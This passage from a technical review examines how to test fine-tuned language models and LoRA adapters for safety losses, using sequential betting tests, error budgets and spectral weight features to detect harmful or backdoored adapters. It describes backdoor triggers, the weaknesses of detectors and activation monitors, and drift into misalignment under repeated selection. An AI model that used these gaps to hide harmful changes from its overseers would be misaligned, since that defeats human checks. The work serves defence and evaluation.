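The same problem affects the comparison with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Repeating that test after every batch of 25 prompts gave false alarm rates of 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% for the three models, against 4.2%, 0% and 0% for the betting test, a total of four false alarms against one. Checking an ordinary test repeatedly does increase its false alarm rate, but this experiment adds little evidence of that.

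The 80% figure is more worrying for a release decision, because more than one run in five raised no alarm about a model that the researchers had trained on unsafe answers. Toxicity is also a narrow measure of safety, because a polite and accurate answer to a request for help with a crime may score close to zero.

### Choosing a tolerance

A test with ε = 0 will eventually detect any difference, including harmless ones. Richter and colleagues therefore looked for a natural unit for measuring acceptable change. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on five mixtures of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and writing code from text. All five mixtures raised the model's average toxicity. The most toxic model was trained on a mixture that included describing code and detecting stereotypes. It differed more from the original than did a Llama model that other developers had trained to refuse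 less.

The researchers set the smallest tolerance to 0.0038, the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. At this tolerance, the test detected all five fine-tunes in all 24 runs. Detection became rarer as the tolerance rose towards a fine-tune's estimated distance, as it should. For one fine-tune, however, the test raised three alarms in 24 runs at two settings where it should have raised almost none. The researchers put the chance of this at 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three alarms at a true rate of 5%. The chance of three or more is 11.6%, so luck is a reasonable explanation.

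Another possibility is that these alarms were correct. The distance is a maximum over all the functions the network could learn, and a network trained on limited data will usually underestimate it. When the researchers trained on more data, their estimates for two damaged checkpoints kept rising until the prompts ran out. If the estimate for this fine-tune was also too low, its true distance was above the tolerance. The researchers' practical estimate also depends on the batch size and the maximum number of prompts, so a developer cannot reuse a value such as 0.0038 in another test. A margin in percentage points is much easier to explain and defend.

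The translation experiments show how a tolerance based on a reference change can go wrong. The behaviour score was BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The researchers set ε to the distance between Llama3-8B with a plain prompt and the same model with examples in its prompt. Adding the examples had raised its score from 0.168 to 0.177. They then compared the plainly prompted model with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

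With larger models, the test detected nothing in ten runs of up to 600 samples. Adding examples to the prompt had raised Llama3-70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121, almost as high as the 0.123 of the comparison model, Aya-23-35B. This reference change was so large that the tolerance based on it covered the whole difference between the two models. If a developer sets the tolerance using a change that happens to be harmful, the test could miss an equally harmful update.

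### Reversing the null hypothesis

The test's distance measure is symmetric, so an alarm can mean that a model has improved or got worse. The test flagged Aya-23-8B, for example, which was the better translator. An alarm about toxicity could likewise mean that a model has become less toxic, so the tester has to check the scores. The absence of an alarm does not show that a model is safe, because failing to reject the null hypothesis that nothing important changed does not prove it. The test is therefore suited to monitoring when a model needs a full evaluation, as Richter and colleagues propose. They also say that it is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

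A release test can use the same betting game with the null hypothesis reversed. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set up separate games that bet on an average being higher or lower than a given value. For a fine-tuning update, let x be 1 if only the candidate complies with a harmful prompt, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they agree. The average of x is the worsening. The null hypothesis is that it is at least the margin m, and each prompt multiplies the wealth by

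1 + λ(m − x),

where the tester chooses the size of the bet, λ, before seeing the answer. If the candidate really is worse by m or more, the average factor is at most 1, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer releases the model when it does. A second game with the factor 1 + λ(x − m) bets that the worsening is above the margin, and the developer blocks the model if that wealth reaches 20 first. These are the factors for a margin of 2 points and λ = 0.5:

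| Result on one prompt | Release game | Block game |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | × 1.01 | × 0.99 |
| Only the candidate complies | × 0.51 | × 1.49 |
| Only the incumbent complies | × 1.51 | × 0.49 |

Each prompt on which the models agree now adds a little evidence for release. If the models never disagree, the release game takes 302 prompts to reach 20. If an unchanged model disagrees with the incumbent on 2.4% of prompts, half in each direction, the game takes about 470 prompts on average. A candidate that newly complies with 11% of prompts and newly refuses 1% is blocked after about 115 prompts. The probability of each kind of error stays below 5% no matter when the developer stops testing.

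The size of the bet strongly affects how quickly a candidate near the margin passes. If the candidate newly complies with 1.8% of prompts and newly refuses 0.6%, its true worsening is 1.2 points, so it should pass. With λ = 0.5 its wealth hardly grows, because each new compliance nearly halves it. With λ = 0.28 it passes after roughly 2,600 prompts. The best λ isn't known beforehand, so the tester can divide the starting wealth among several values and add up the results, which keeps the game fair. If the true worsening equals the margin, both games may run forever, so the developer also needs to set a maximum number of prompts, after which the incumbent stays.

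For graded scores, the tester would need a different directional test. *Betting on Bets* (2026) develops betting tests for stochastic dominance, which holds when one model is at least as likely as the other to score above any given threshold.

### Saving prompts with results from earlier models

A simpler way to stop early is to stop once the remaining answers can't change the verdict. If a rule allows at most 5 harmful answers in 100, for example, a model fails at the sixth. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies this idea to a paired test of LoRA updates on Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The shortened test always reaches the same verdict as the full one, and on updates that made the model worse, it skipped up to 71.4% of the planned queries. It measures accuracy, and its null hypothesis is that the update brought no improvement. Requiring an improvement would be too strict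 for most safety tests, since an update that teaches a model to write better code only has to leave its refusals unchanged.

Chen and Li also reuse the incumbent's old answers, so the developer doesn't have to run it again. A developer often picks the incumbent because it scored best among several models on some set of questions, and part of that score was luck. Reusing the same questions makes a false pass less likely because the update has to beat that lucky score, although statisticians usually advise against such reuse. Chen and Li prove that the error limit holds if the developer fixed the training recipes before seeing the scores. Their proof covers a test with no margin, so a non-inferiority version would need its own proof.

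Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the records of earlier models to predict how a new one will do on each question. They bet separately against each possible value of the model's average score and keep the values for which the wealth from betting has stayed below 1/α. The range of remaining values shrinks as answers arrive, and with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) it contains the true average at every moment. For each answer, the test uses the predicted average plus a correction for how far the answer differed from its prediction. Accurate predictions keep the corrections small and can narrow the range faster. The test is still valid if the predictions are poor, but it takes longer.

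A company that has tested dozens of adapters on the same harmful prompts has records of this kind, and could release a model once the range for how much it has worsened lies entirely below the margin. The method should carry over from right-or-wrong answers to safe-or-harmful ones, although Hsu and Shekhar have not tried this. The company could also use its records to ask the most informative prompts first. In Hsu and Shekhar's simulations with 500 questions, however, no way of choosing questions was best in every case, and picking them at random was often competitive. If a rule almost never asks some questions, an answer to one of them carries a very large weight, so the tester has to bet cautiously. For refusals, random selection also has the advantage of still checking the prompts that earlier models always refused.

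### A long series of small losses

Repeated fine-tuning can reduce a model's safety even when the training data are ordinary. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law, code, finance and science, one after another. They measured safety with a combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, and also tried their own training method, which is meant to preserve safety.

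| | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The losses from ordinary training are so large that any sensible test would reject the first update. The protected model is harder to test because it loses no more than 2.7 points in any single update. Each of the five updates is therefore within a 3-point margin of the previous version, but the total loss is 9.8 points.

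Guo and colleagues check for this by comparing each version with the original. After every update, they give the model 200 harmful prompts and add a short round of safety training if its refusal rate is below 95% of the original rate. The refusal rate was that low in only 3 of 15 checks over the first three updates, although the combined score had fallen by almost 7%. This is probably because the check counts only refusals, while the combined score also includes truthfulness and bias. Comparing each version with the original can therefore miss changes in behaviours that the check doesn't measure.

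Feng and colleagues simulated diagnostic software and found that the choice of reference had large effects. The table gives the share of disease cases that the last approved version detected. In one simulation the proposed versions got steadily worse, and in the other they improved at first, then alternately declined and recovered.

| New version has to be acceptable compared with | Steady decline (78.8% at the start) | Alternating (69.7% at the start) |
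|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with all approved versions came close to the better result in both cases, but the number of comparisons grows with every release. A developer can get much of the benefit from two comparisons, one with the last version and one with the original, each with its own margin. If the protected Llama model had to stay within 3 points of its predecessor and 5 points of the original, the third update would fail because it is 6.2 points from the original. When a version is clearly safer, the developer can make it the new fixed reference so that later updates cannot undo the gain.

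### Sharing an error budget over releases

A developer can divide a total risk of a false pass equally among releases only if they know how many there will be. Feng and colleagues instead control the total within a moving window of tests. Each test uses part of a fixed allowance of risk, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. The developer can also reduce the risk with each release, for example by giving release number k a risk of 5%/(k(k + 1)). These risks add up to no more than 5% however many releases follow.

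Betting tests can meet such budgets with fairly few extra prompts, because the number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The table shows how many prompts a company needs if it updates an adapter every week. It uses the release game from above, with an unchanged model that disagrees with the incumbent on 2.4% of prompts.

| Budget | Risk in week 52 | Wealth needed | Average number of prompts | Most the risks can add up to in a year |
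|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every test | 5% | 20 | 470 | no useful limit |
| 5% for any 13 weeks | 0.38% | 260 | 860 | 20% |
| 5% for the year | 0.10% | 1,040 | 1,070 | 5% |
| 5% for all time | 0.002% | 55,120 | 1,670 | 5% |

Cutting the risk per test to one fiftieth therefore takes a little over twice as many prompts. The prompts should be new each week, as with a retest after a failure.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that earlier error budgets of this kind are valid only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A paired test on current prompts is still a fair comparison for those prompts, but chatbot users change what they ask, so a version that passed in January may no longer be acceptable for the requests that arrive in June. The developer therefore needs to keep a working copy of the original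 model so that it can answer the new prompts too.

Using the same kind of test for years may create a deeper problem. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, consider the hypothesis that an aligned system will drift into misalignment after enough modifications, even if developers select every version with fixed but unreliable measures. Developers block versions with visible faults, but versions with faults that the measures miss survive and become the starting point for the next update. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, alignment fell slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of selection steps, but the speed depended heavily on how many agents were stable at the start. They find the evidence mixed and think the hypothesis is probably false for current models.

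Even so, a developer can guard against it with little effort by keeping some measures out of release decisions and checking them from time to time. Feng and colleagues found that no automatic policy they studied for medical software could control errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates. They propose a similar safeguard, a full review by human experts every couple of years with automatic approval in between. Language models change faster than diagnostic software, so they would need more frequent reviews.

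## Testing a LoRA adapter from its weights alone

A tester who has a LoRA adapter's file can examine the update without prompting the model. The calculations don't need a GPU, and the weights encode any learned response to a trigger, even if nobody has guessed the trigger. The hard part is finding a summary of the weights that separates harmful adapters from safe ones. Most attempts start from the singular value decomposition.

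### Splitting an update into channels

A weight update ΔW turns a layer's input into an addition to its output. The singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of separate channels:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Channel i responds to the input direction vᵢ and writes to the output direction uᵢ. Its strength is the singular value σᵢ, and the channels are numbered from strongest to weakest. The input directions are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions.

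The 2 × 2 update with rows (12, 4) and (11, 12) has singular values 20 and 5. For the input v₁ = (0.8, 0.6), the first row gives 12 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 12 and the second gives 11 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.6 = 16. The output (12, 16) is 20 times u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The input v₂ = (0.6, −0.8) gives (4, −3), which is 5 times u₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Any other input is a mixture of v₁ and v₂, so these two channels describe the update completely.

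A rank-8 adapter has at most eight channels in each matrix, and the tester can find them without building ΔW, a shortcut that isn't available for a fully fine-tuned model. The standard QR decomposition factors B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where each Q has perpendicular columns of length 1. Then ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ. Multiplying by the Q matrices changes directions but not strengths, so the 8 × 8 matrix R_B R_Aᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as ΔW.

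From the channels the tester computes a few features:

| Feature | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm (size of the update) | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 20.6 |
| Stable rank | (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁² | 1.06 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.80 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.50 |
| Effective rank | e raised to the entropy | 1.65 |

The last four describe how the update's strength is spread over its channels. An update with a single channel has a stable rank of 1 and an entropy of 0, while one with two equally strong channels has a stable rank of 2 and an entropy of 0.69.

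None of these features depends on where the channels point. An update that teaches a model to write recipes and one that removes its refusals could have the same singular values. To include direction, a tester can average some adapters known to be healthy into a healthy centroid, then take the cosine of the angle between the centroid's leading output direction and the candidate's. A cosine of 1 means the two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the centroid's leading direction were (0.8, 0.6), the cosine in the example would be 0.96, an angle of 16 degrees. Reversing both u₁ and v₁ leaves ΔW unchanged, so the tester has to align the signs before taking the cosine.

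### Thirty-eight adapters made to order

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether such features reveal what an adapter was trained to do. Paul preregistered the hypotheses and trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each had rank 8 and changed the query and value matrices in all 28 of the model's attention layers. The training data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of answer pairs in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful answer.

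| Group | Adapters | How Paul made them | Average harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, with different seeds | 11.2% |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | Preference training towards the more harmful answer | 26.6% |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | Preference training towards the less helpful answer | 15.3% |
| Steered against refusal | 6 | No training; a direction written into the adapter | Text was incoherent |
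| Steered towards sycophancy | 4 | The same | Text was incoherent |
| Left over from a pilot | 4 | Mixed | Not used in the main analyses |

The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO) for 50 to 2,000 steps. For the steered adapters, Paul computed the average difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and wrote it into the LoRA matrices.

The detector was a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the adapter has drifted. Paul trained it on 23 adapters and tested it on 11, holding back the four sycophancy adapters. The usual measure for such detectors is the AUC, the chance that a random harmful adapter scores above a random safe one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector.

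The AUC was 1.00, with no adapter misclassified, and it was also 1.00 for every pair of the four main groups. Within each drifted group, the detector's score rose almost perfectly with the amount of training or steering. The cosines with the healthy centroid had the largest weights in the detector, on average ten times those of the shape features and thirty times those of the size features. Size alone can be misleading. In the pilot, after 600 steps of harmful training, the norm, stable rank and effective rank had all come within 4% of the healthy average, but the model's behaviour was further from healthy than at any earlier checkpoint.

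With only eleven adapters in the test, zero errors are compatible with a true error rate of up to 24% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/11)). False alarms can occur only on healthy adapters, and a 70/30 split of ten healthy adapters leaves about three for the test. Zero false alarms on three adapters are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 63%.

### Harm or training method

All ten healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, and most of the drifted ones came from DPO, so a detector that had learned only to recognise DPO would get nearly the same results. A larger test of the same kind would still have this problem.

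There is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning and DPO change a model's weights in different ways, even when neither does any harm. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on solutions to mathematics problems. The supervised and DPO updates were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.06. The DPO update was 13 times smaller, and its average effective rank was 24.5, compared with about 16 for the supervised update. The leading output directions of the two updates, the kind of feature Paul's detector relies on most, had an average cosine of 0.11. Two supervised runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.99 on the same measure.

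Nikolich and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for DPO, and they found that changing the learning rate tenfold also shifts an update's direction considerably. DPO itself may therefore explain only part of the gap. This hardly matters for Paul's result, because the learning rate, like DPO, is part of the training recipe and has nothing to do with harm.

One group of Paul's own adapters also supports this. The detector gave the DPO adapters a drift probability near 0.999, including those trained towards unhelpful answers. Yet those adapters gave harmful answers only 4.1 points more often than the healthy ones. Paul attributes this small difference to the prompts, which measure harmful compliance, whereas this training damages helpfulness. That is reasonable, and these adapters probably did get worse at something. But a developer who wanted to know about refusals and had set a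 margin of five points would have had six false alarms.

The missing control is a group of adapters trained with DPO towards the answers people preferred. If the detector flagged those adapters too, it would be detecting the use of DPO.

Comparing the two inverted objectives is a better test, since both groups were trained with the same method, seed, learning rate and number of examples. The AUC was again 1.00, but the test had only five adapters, three of one kind and two of the other. That makes six pairs, and a random ranking would get all six right one time in ten. Paul also reports an AUC of 0.83 from the value matrices alone and 0.50 from the query matrices alone, and suggests that query matrices show that something changed while value matrices show what changed, but the two results differ by only two pairs, with five correct for the value matrices and three for the query matrices.

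Paul's stronger evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Without using labels, the analysis of the DPO adapters' complete updates found a direction that perfectly separated the two objectives and was unrelated to the number of steps. A lucky choice of test adapters is therefore an unlikely explanation.

It doesn't make the adapters independent, however. Each DPO run used 200 examples and the same seed, and the runs within a group differed mainly in length. At eight examples per step, the longest run went through its 200 examples 80 times. The eight inverted-harmlessness adapters are therefore close to being eight checkpoints from a single run, and the six inverted-helpfulness adapters are close to being six checkpoints from another. The detector might separate two such groups just as cleanly if both datasets were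 harmless. To show that it detects the objective, Paul would need several runs per objective, each with its own seed and sample of examples, and would have to test the detector on runs left out of its training.

### Adapters made another way

Paul also trained a detector on only the healthy and DPO adapters and applied it to the steered ones. The AUC was 0.00, which Paul interprets as every steered adapter receiving a lower drift score than every DPO adapter. Paul concludes that a monitor trained on DPO would pass steered adapters as safe. The ordering alone does not prove this, because a steered adapter could score below the DPO adapters but still above the healthy ones.

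A tester could fix an AUC of zero by reversing the score, but only if they already knew how the adapter was made, because the reversal would make the detector fail on DPO adapters.

The steered adapters were also broken. At every strength that Paul tried, the model produced repetitive nonsense. Llama Guard, the judge, labelled 99.4% of it unsafe, while GPT-4o found no harmful answer among 300. The experiment therefore contains no working harmful adapter made by a second method, and the reversed scores may be peculiar to the broken ones. Paul acknowledges this. The experiment also does not show whether the detector would recognise harmful supervised fine-tuning, the method that Qi and colleagues used. That would be the most useful transfer test for a release decision, because supervised fine-tuning also produced the healthy adapters.

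Paul suggests calibrating a separate detector for each training method and adding a general anomaly detector for unknown methods. This is practical for a company that knows which method it used. Someone who downloads an adapter would have to trust the uploader's description of how it was trained, or infer the method from the weights being tested.

### From geometry to behaviour

To find out whether the score predicts harm, Paul tested the models on the 330 prompts written by Qi and colleagues. The answers were judged by the smaller, one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, although the registered plan named the larger one. Training on inverted harmlessness raised the harmful-response rate from 11.2% to 26.6%. Scoring a sample of the answers with GPT-4o also showed an increase, but of 11.3 points rather than 15.4. Harmful responses increased with more training, then levelled off between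 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between the drift score and the harmful-response rate was 0.72. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The drift scores form two tight clusters, near 0.001 for healthy adapters and near 0.999 for DPO ones. If a score had only two values, one for each training method, and every DPO adapter was more harmful than every healthy one, the rank correlation would be 0.85 with ten adapters in one group and 14 in the other. A score could therefore reach 0.72 without containing any information about how harmful an individual adapter is. Paul also attributes the correlation mainly to the boundary between the groups.

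Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the norm of the update ranked the adapters by harm almost perfectly (about 0.99). This is expected for points along a single training path, because the norm and the harm both grow with the number of training steps. The norm could still help a developer who already knows that a recipe does damage estimate how much. For a new recipe, a large norm could just as well mean that the model has learned a lot of harmless material.

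### Backdoored adapters

A backdoor is misbehaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off. For example, an adapter might print "HACKED" whenever the prompt contains the token "cf". The model that Qi and colleagues built also had a backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) developed a detector for backdoors.

A later version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests detectors on rank-16 adapters that change four attention matrices in a single layer. The detectors use five features of each matrix, or 20 per adapter: the largest singular value, the norm, the concentration, the entropy and the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. A separate logistic regression was fitted for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 benign and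 100 poisoned adapters, and tested on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly. The earlier version had reported 97% accuracy on Llama adapters with less than 2% false alarms.

With no false alarms on 50 benign test adapters per model, the true false alarm rate could still be about 6%. The 20-feature test may also share the known weakness of Paul's. The benign adapters came from eight public datasets covering instructions, mathematics, code and other tasks. The researchers report the poisoned adapters' triggers and share of poisoned examples (1%, 3% or 5%), but not the dataset that carried the poison. They also don't report the learning rate or the number of steps for either group. If the poisoned adapters all came from one dataset, or were trained for longer, the detector could have learned to recognize that difference instead of the poisoning.

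Some of the signal does come from the backdoor itself. For the Llama adapters, the researchers translated the leading output direction of one matrix into words and looked for a variant of "HACK" among the top 20, counting its absence as rank 21. The average rank was 21.0 for benign adapters, 20.4 for those with 1% poison, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. The detector also caught the 1% adapters, where the word was almost always missing, so it must have used some other trace of the poison or a difference in the recipe.

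The test adapters also had the same two triggers as the training adapters. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on unfamiliar attacks, using PADBench, a public library of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters. They compared three detectors: the first, five-feature version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues; PEFTGuard, which feeds the raw weight updates to a neural network; and their own Z-PEFT, which computes the features separately for each attention head (a slice of the attention matrices that works in parallel with the others) in every layer. Each detector was trained on three attacks against Llama-2-7B adapters for sorting news articles, and the table gives its AUC on the fourth.

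| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| RIPPLE | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Syntactic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| StyleBkd | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The five-feature detector did no better than guessing on average. It scored only 0.45 even when it trained and tested on the same attack, RIPPLE, so unfamiliar attacks don't fully explain the failure. The retest doesn't refute the 100% result, because PADBench adapters differ from those the detector was designed for and nobody has yet run the 20-feature version on them. But it does make it more likely that the 100% result came from a peculiarity of the original adapters. PEFTGuard might have done better with more time, since Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours, while Z-PEFT needed half an hour.

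Z-PEFT can perform much worse on an attack that is missing from its training set. In a broader experiment with several datasets, ranks and types of adapter, its AUC on an attack named Alpaca fell from 1.00 to 0.64 when examples of that attack were left out of training. A tester can't know beforehand what kind of new attack will appear.

Neither group tested an attacker who shapes the adapter to look normal. Their results also don't cover accidental damage, because the detectors learned only from planted triggers.

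### Image adapters and a detector trained on harmless examples

The most careful design comes from image generation. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute want to find adapters that make an image model produce child sexual abuse material. They can't train such adapters as examples, and generating images to test a suspect adapter may be illegal. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), they trained detectors only on harmless adapters, using the apparent age of the people pictured as a stand-in for whether an adapter produces abuse material.

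The test uses the leading output direction u₁ from each of 16 attention matrices, joined into one list of 12,480 numbers. The reasoning is that an adapter for one subject has to detect a cue in the input and then add that subject to the output. If ΔW consists of a single channel, u₁ is the direction it adds, whatever the strength of the update. On 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven kinds of subject, u₁ identified the subject with an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the norms. It separated adapters trained on adults, youths and children with an AUC of 0.99.

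Africa and colleagues randomised the rank, learning rate and optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) separately for each adapter. They then tried to predict these settings from u₁ and did no better than chance. Paul's study needed a control like this to show that the detector isn't picking up the training settings.

They also tested whether the detector recognised the subject or only the dataset the pictures came from. A bird detector trained on one collection of bird pictures scored 0.77 or 0.85 on adapters from the other, depending on which collection it was trained on, and 0.96 when trained on both. Most of the signal came from the subject, but some came from the dataset.

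When the researchers applied the age detector to 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, it did not confidently misclassify any of them. When they hid the age of the people pictured behind a trigger word, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.83, though it was still 0.96 for the child category. Adding noise to the weights, rescaling them or storing them less precisely made almost no difference. Two other evasion methods worked moderately well, and the researchers withheld the details.

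The detector has never been tested on a harmful adapter, so how well it would detect one is unknown. It also needs many labelled examples. In *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, Duszenko and Bielak (2025) used the weights of image adapters to sort them into ten subjects. Their best accuracy was 42% with a collection of 1,000 adapters and 93% with 50,000. No study of harmful language-model adapters has had close to 50,000 for one base model, although telling harmful adapters from safe ones may take fewer examples than telling ten subjects apart.

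Applying the method to accidental damage in language models would be harder for another reason. An image adapter usually teaches one subject, which dominates the update. In a customer-service adapter, the strongest channel probably encodes the customer-service task, and any loss of refusals may be in a weaker one. In the 2 × 2 example, if the channel of strength 20 were the task and the channel of strength 5 were the damage, u₁ would show only the task. Using several leading directions would help if they included the damage and if harmful updates pointed in a recognisable direction.

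### How many flagged adapters are harmful

Even a detector with a good AUC can flag more safe adapters than harmful ones, depending on how common harmful adapters are and where the tester sets the threshold. Suppose a platform screens 10,000 adapters, of which 1% are harmful, with a detector that catches 95% of harmful adapters and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful adapters and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 16% of the 590 flagged adapters are harmful.

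In general, if p is the share of adapters that are harmful, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flagged adapters that are harmful = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

| Harmful among 10,000 | Flagged | Harmful among the flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,300 | 83% |
| 1% | 590 | 16% |
| 0.2% | 518 | 4% |

Nobody knows the true share on public platforms. Africa and colleagues give a rough indication for backdoors: they found 13,224 public image adapters with detailed training records, and 0.2% of these combined a rare trigger word with training that keeps the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Many of those may be harmless. The share that exceeds the margin could be much higher among a company's own fine-tunes, in which case the same detector would be right more often.

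If 1% of the adapters are harmful, the detector could still save a lot of work as a first step. The platform would run prompt tests on the 590 flagged adapters instead of all 10,000, though it would miss five harmful ones among the 9,410 it let through. Automatically blocking every flagged adapter would stop 95 harmful adapters, but it would also block 495 from honest uploaders.

Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the harmful share of the flagged adapters from 16% to 91%, if the detector still caught 95% of the harmful ones. But to show that the rate is that low, a tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 safe adapters without a single false alarm, and those adapters would have to resemble the ones people upload. Pitzalis and colleagues didn't have to choose a threshold for their accuracy figures, because they used the known number of backdoored adapters in the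 test set. A platform doesn't have that number, so it would have to set its threshold on safe adapters and accept whatever detection rate results.

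## Reading the weight difference of a fully fine-tuned model

To recover the update from a fully fine-tuned model, a tester has to subtract the incumbent's exact weights from its weights, matrix by matrix. Training changes nearly every entry, so the singular value decomposition of a 4096 × 4096 update has up to 4,096 channels, compared with eight for a rank-8 adapter. Many of the 4,096 may contain little but noise from rounding and from the random order of the training examples.

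### Finding structure in a dense update

The decomposition itself takes little compute. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and the main method in this section uses two matrices from each, one of 4096 × 4096 entries and one of 4096 × 11,008. By standard operation counts, decomposing all 64 matrices takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, roughly as many as running the model on 10,000 tokens. For Llama 2 70B, the count is about 20 times higher. Working out what the channels do takes much more compute, because the tester has to run the model on many conversations.

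*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats each update as a low-rank signal plus independent noise, and discards every channel whose singular value is below a threshold. The method is meant to repair abilities that fine-tuning has damaged, but a tester could use the same threshold to decide which channels to examine. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix of pure noise with standard deviation s, the largest singular value is about 2s√4096 = 128s. The threshold for a square matrix is (4/√3)s√4096, or about 148s. A channel of that strength changes a typical weight by only 148s/4096 = 0.036s, which is too little to notice in the individual weights, but its singular value is larger than noise alone would be expected to produce. The threshold doesn't separate harmful channels from useful ones, and it would discard damage that is weaker than the noise.

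Noise also affects the shape features used on adapters, such as the stable rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) recommends comparing them with the values for random noise, but even this can mislead. The difference between two unrelated models scored 0.077 for stable rank, close to the 0.080 of a real fine-tuning update and far below the 0.336 of noise. A tester should therefore first confirm that the candidate descends from the incumbent, which the cosine between their weights can indicate. The cosine was at least 0.99 for all seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in the study, but between 0.20 and 0.60 for specialist models with far more additional training.

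### Watching the strongest directions in use

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the strongest channels to monitor a fine-tuned model. Their method has four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the old weights from the new ones for the two matrices that write to the layer's output: the last matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the feed-forward block.
2. Decompose each difference and keep its 20 strongest output directions, which gives 40 per layer.
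3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between it and the activations at any token.
4. Flag a new conversation if any cosine falls outside the recorded range.

The idea is that a behaviour learned in fine-tuning, when triggered, pushes the activations unusually far along one of these directions. Subtracting the original weights matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the new weights alone, they caught every attack on two of five backdoored models but only 7% on another, while wrongly flagging about 10% of ordinary conversations.

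They also derive a limit on the rate of false positives, meaning ordinary conversations that the monitor flags. Suppose the operator has recorded n − 1 conversations and the next one is of the same kind. Each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest cosine for a given direction, so the new one has a 1/n chance of setting a record high and the same chance of setting a record low. With t directions, the chance that it sets any record is at most 2t/n. The researchers leave out the last three layers, so Llama 2 7B has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions, and after 45,000 conversations the limit is about 5%. Keeping separate ranges for the user's text and the model's doubles it to 10%. The measured rates were around 1% or lower, probably because the same conversations set records for many directions and because the monitor ignores cosines that fall outside the recorded range by less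 than 0.01. The limit no longer applies if users start asking about new subjects.

In the main experiments, the models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. According to the paper's abstract, the monitor stops up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%. The table shows the share of triggered conversations that the monitor flagged by the end of the model's answer.

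| Training method | Trigger | Attacks flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 67% | 0.24% |
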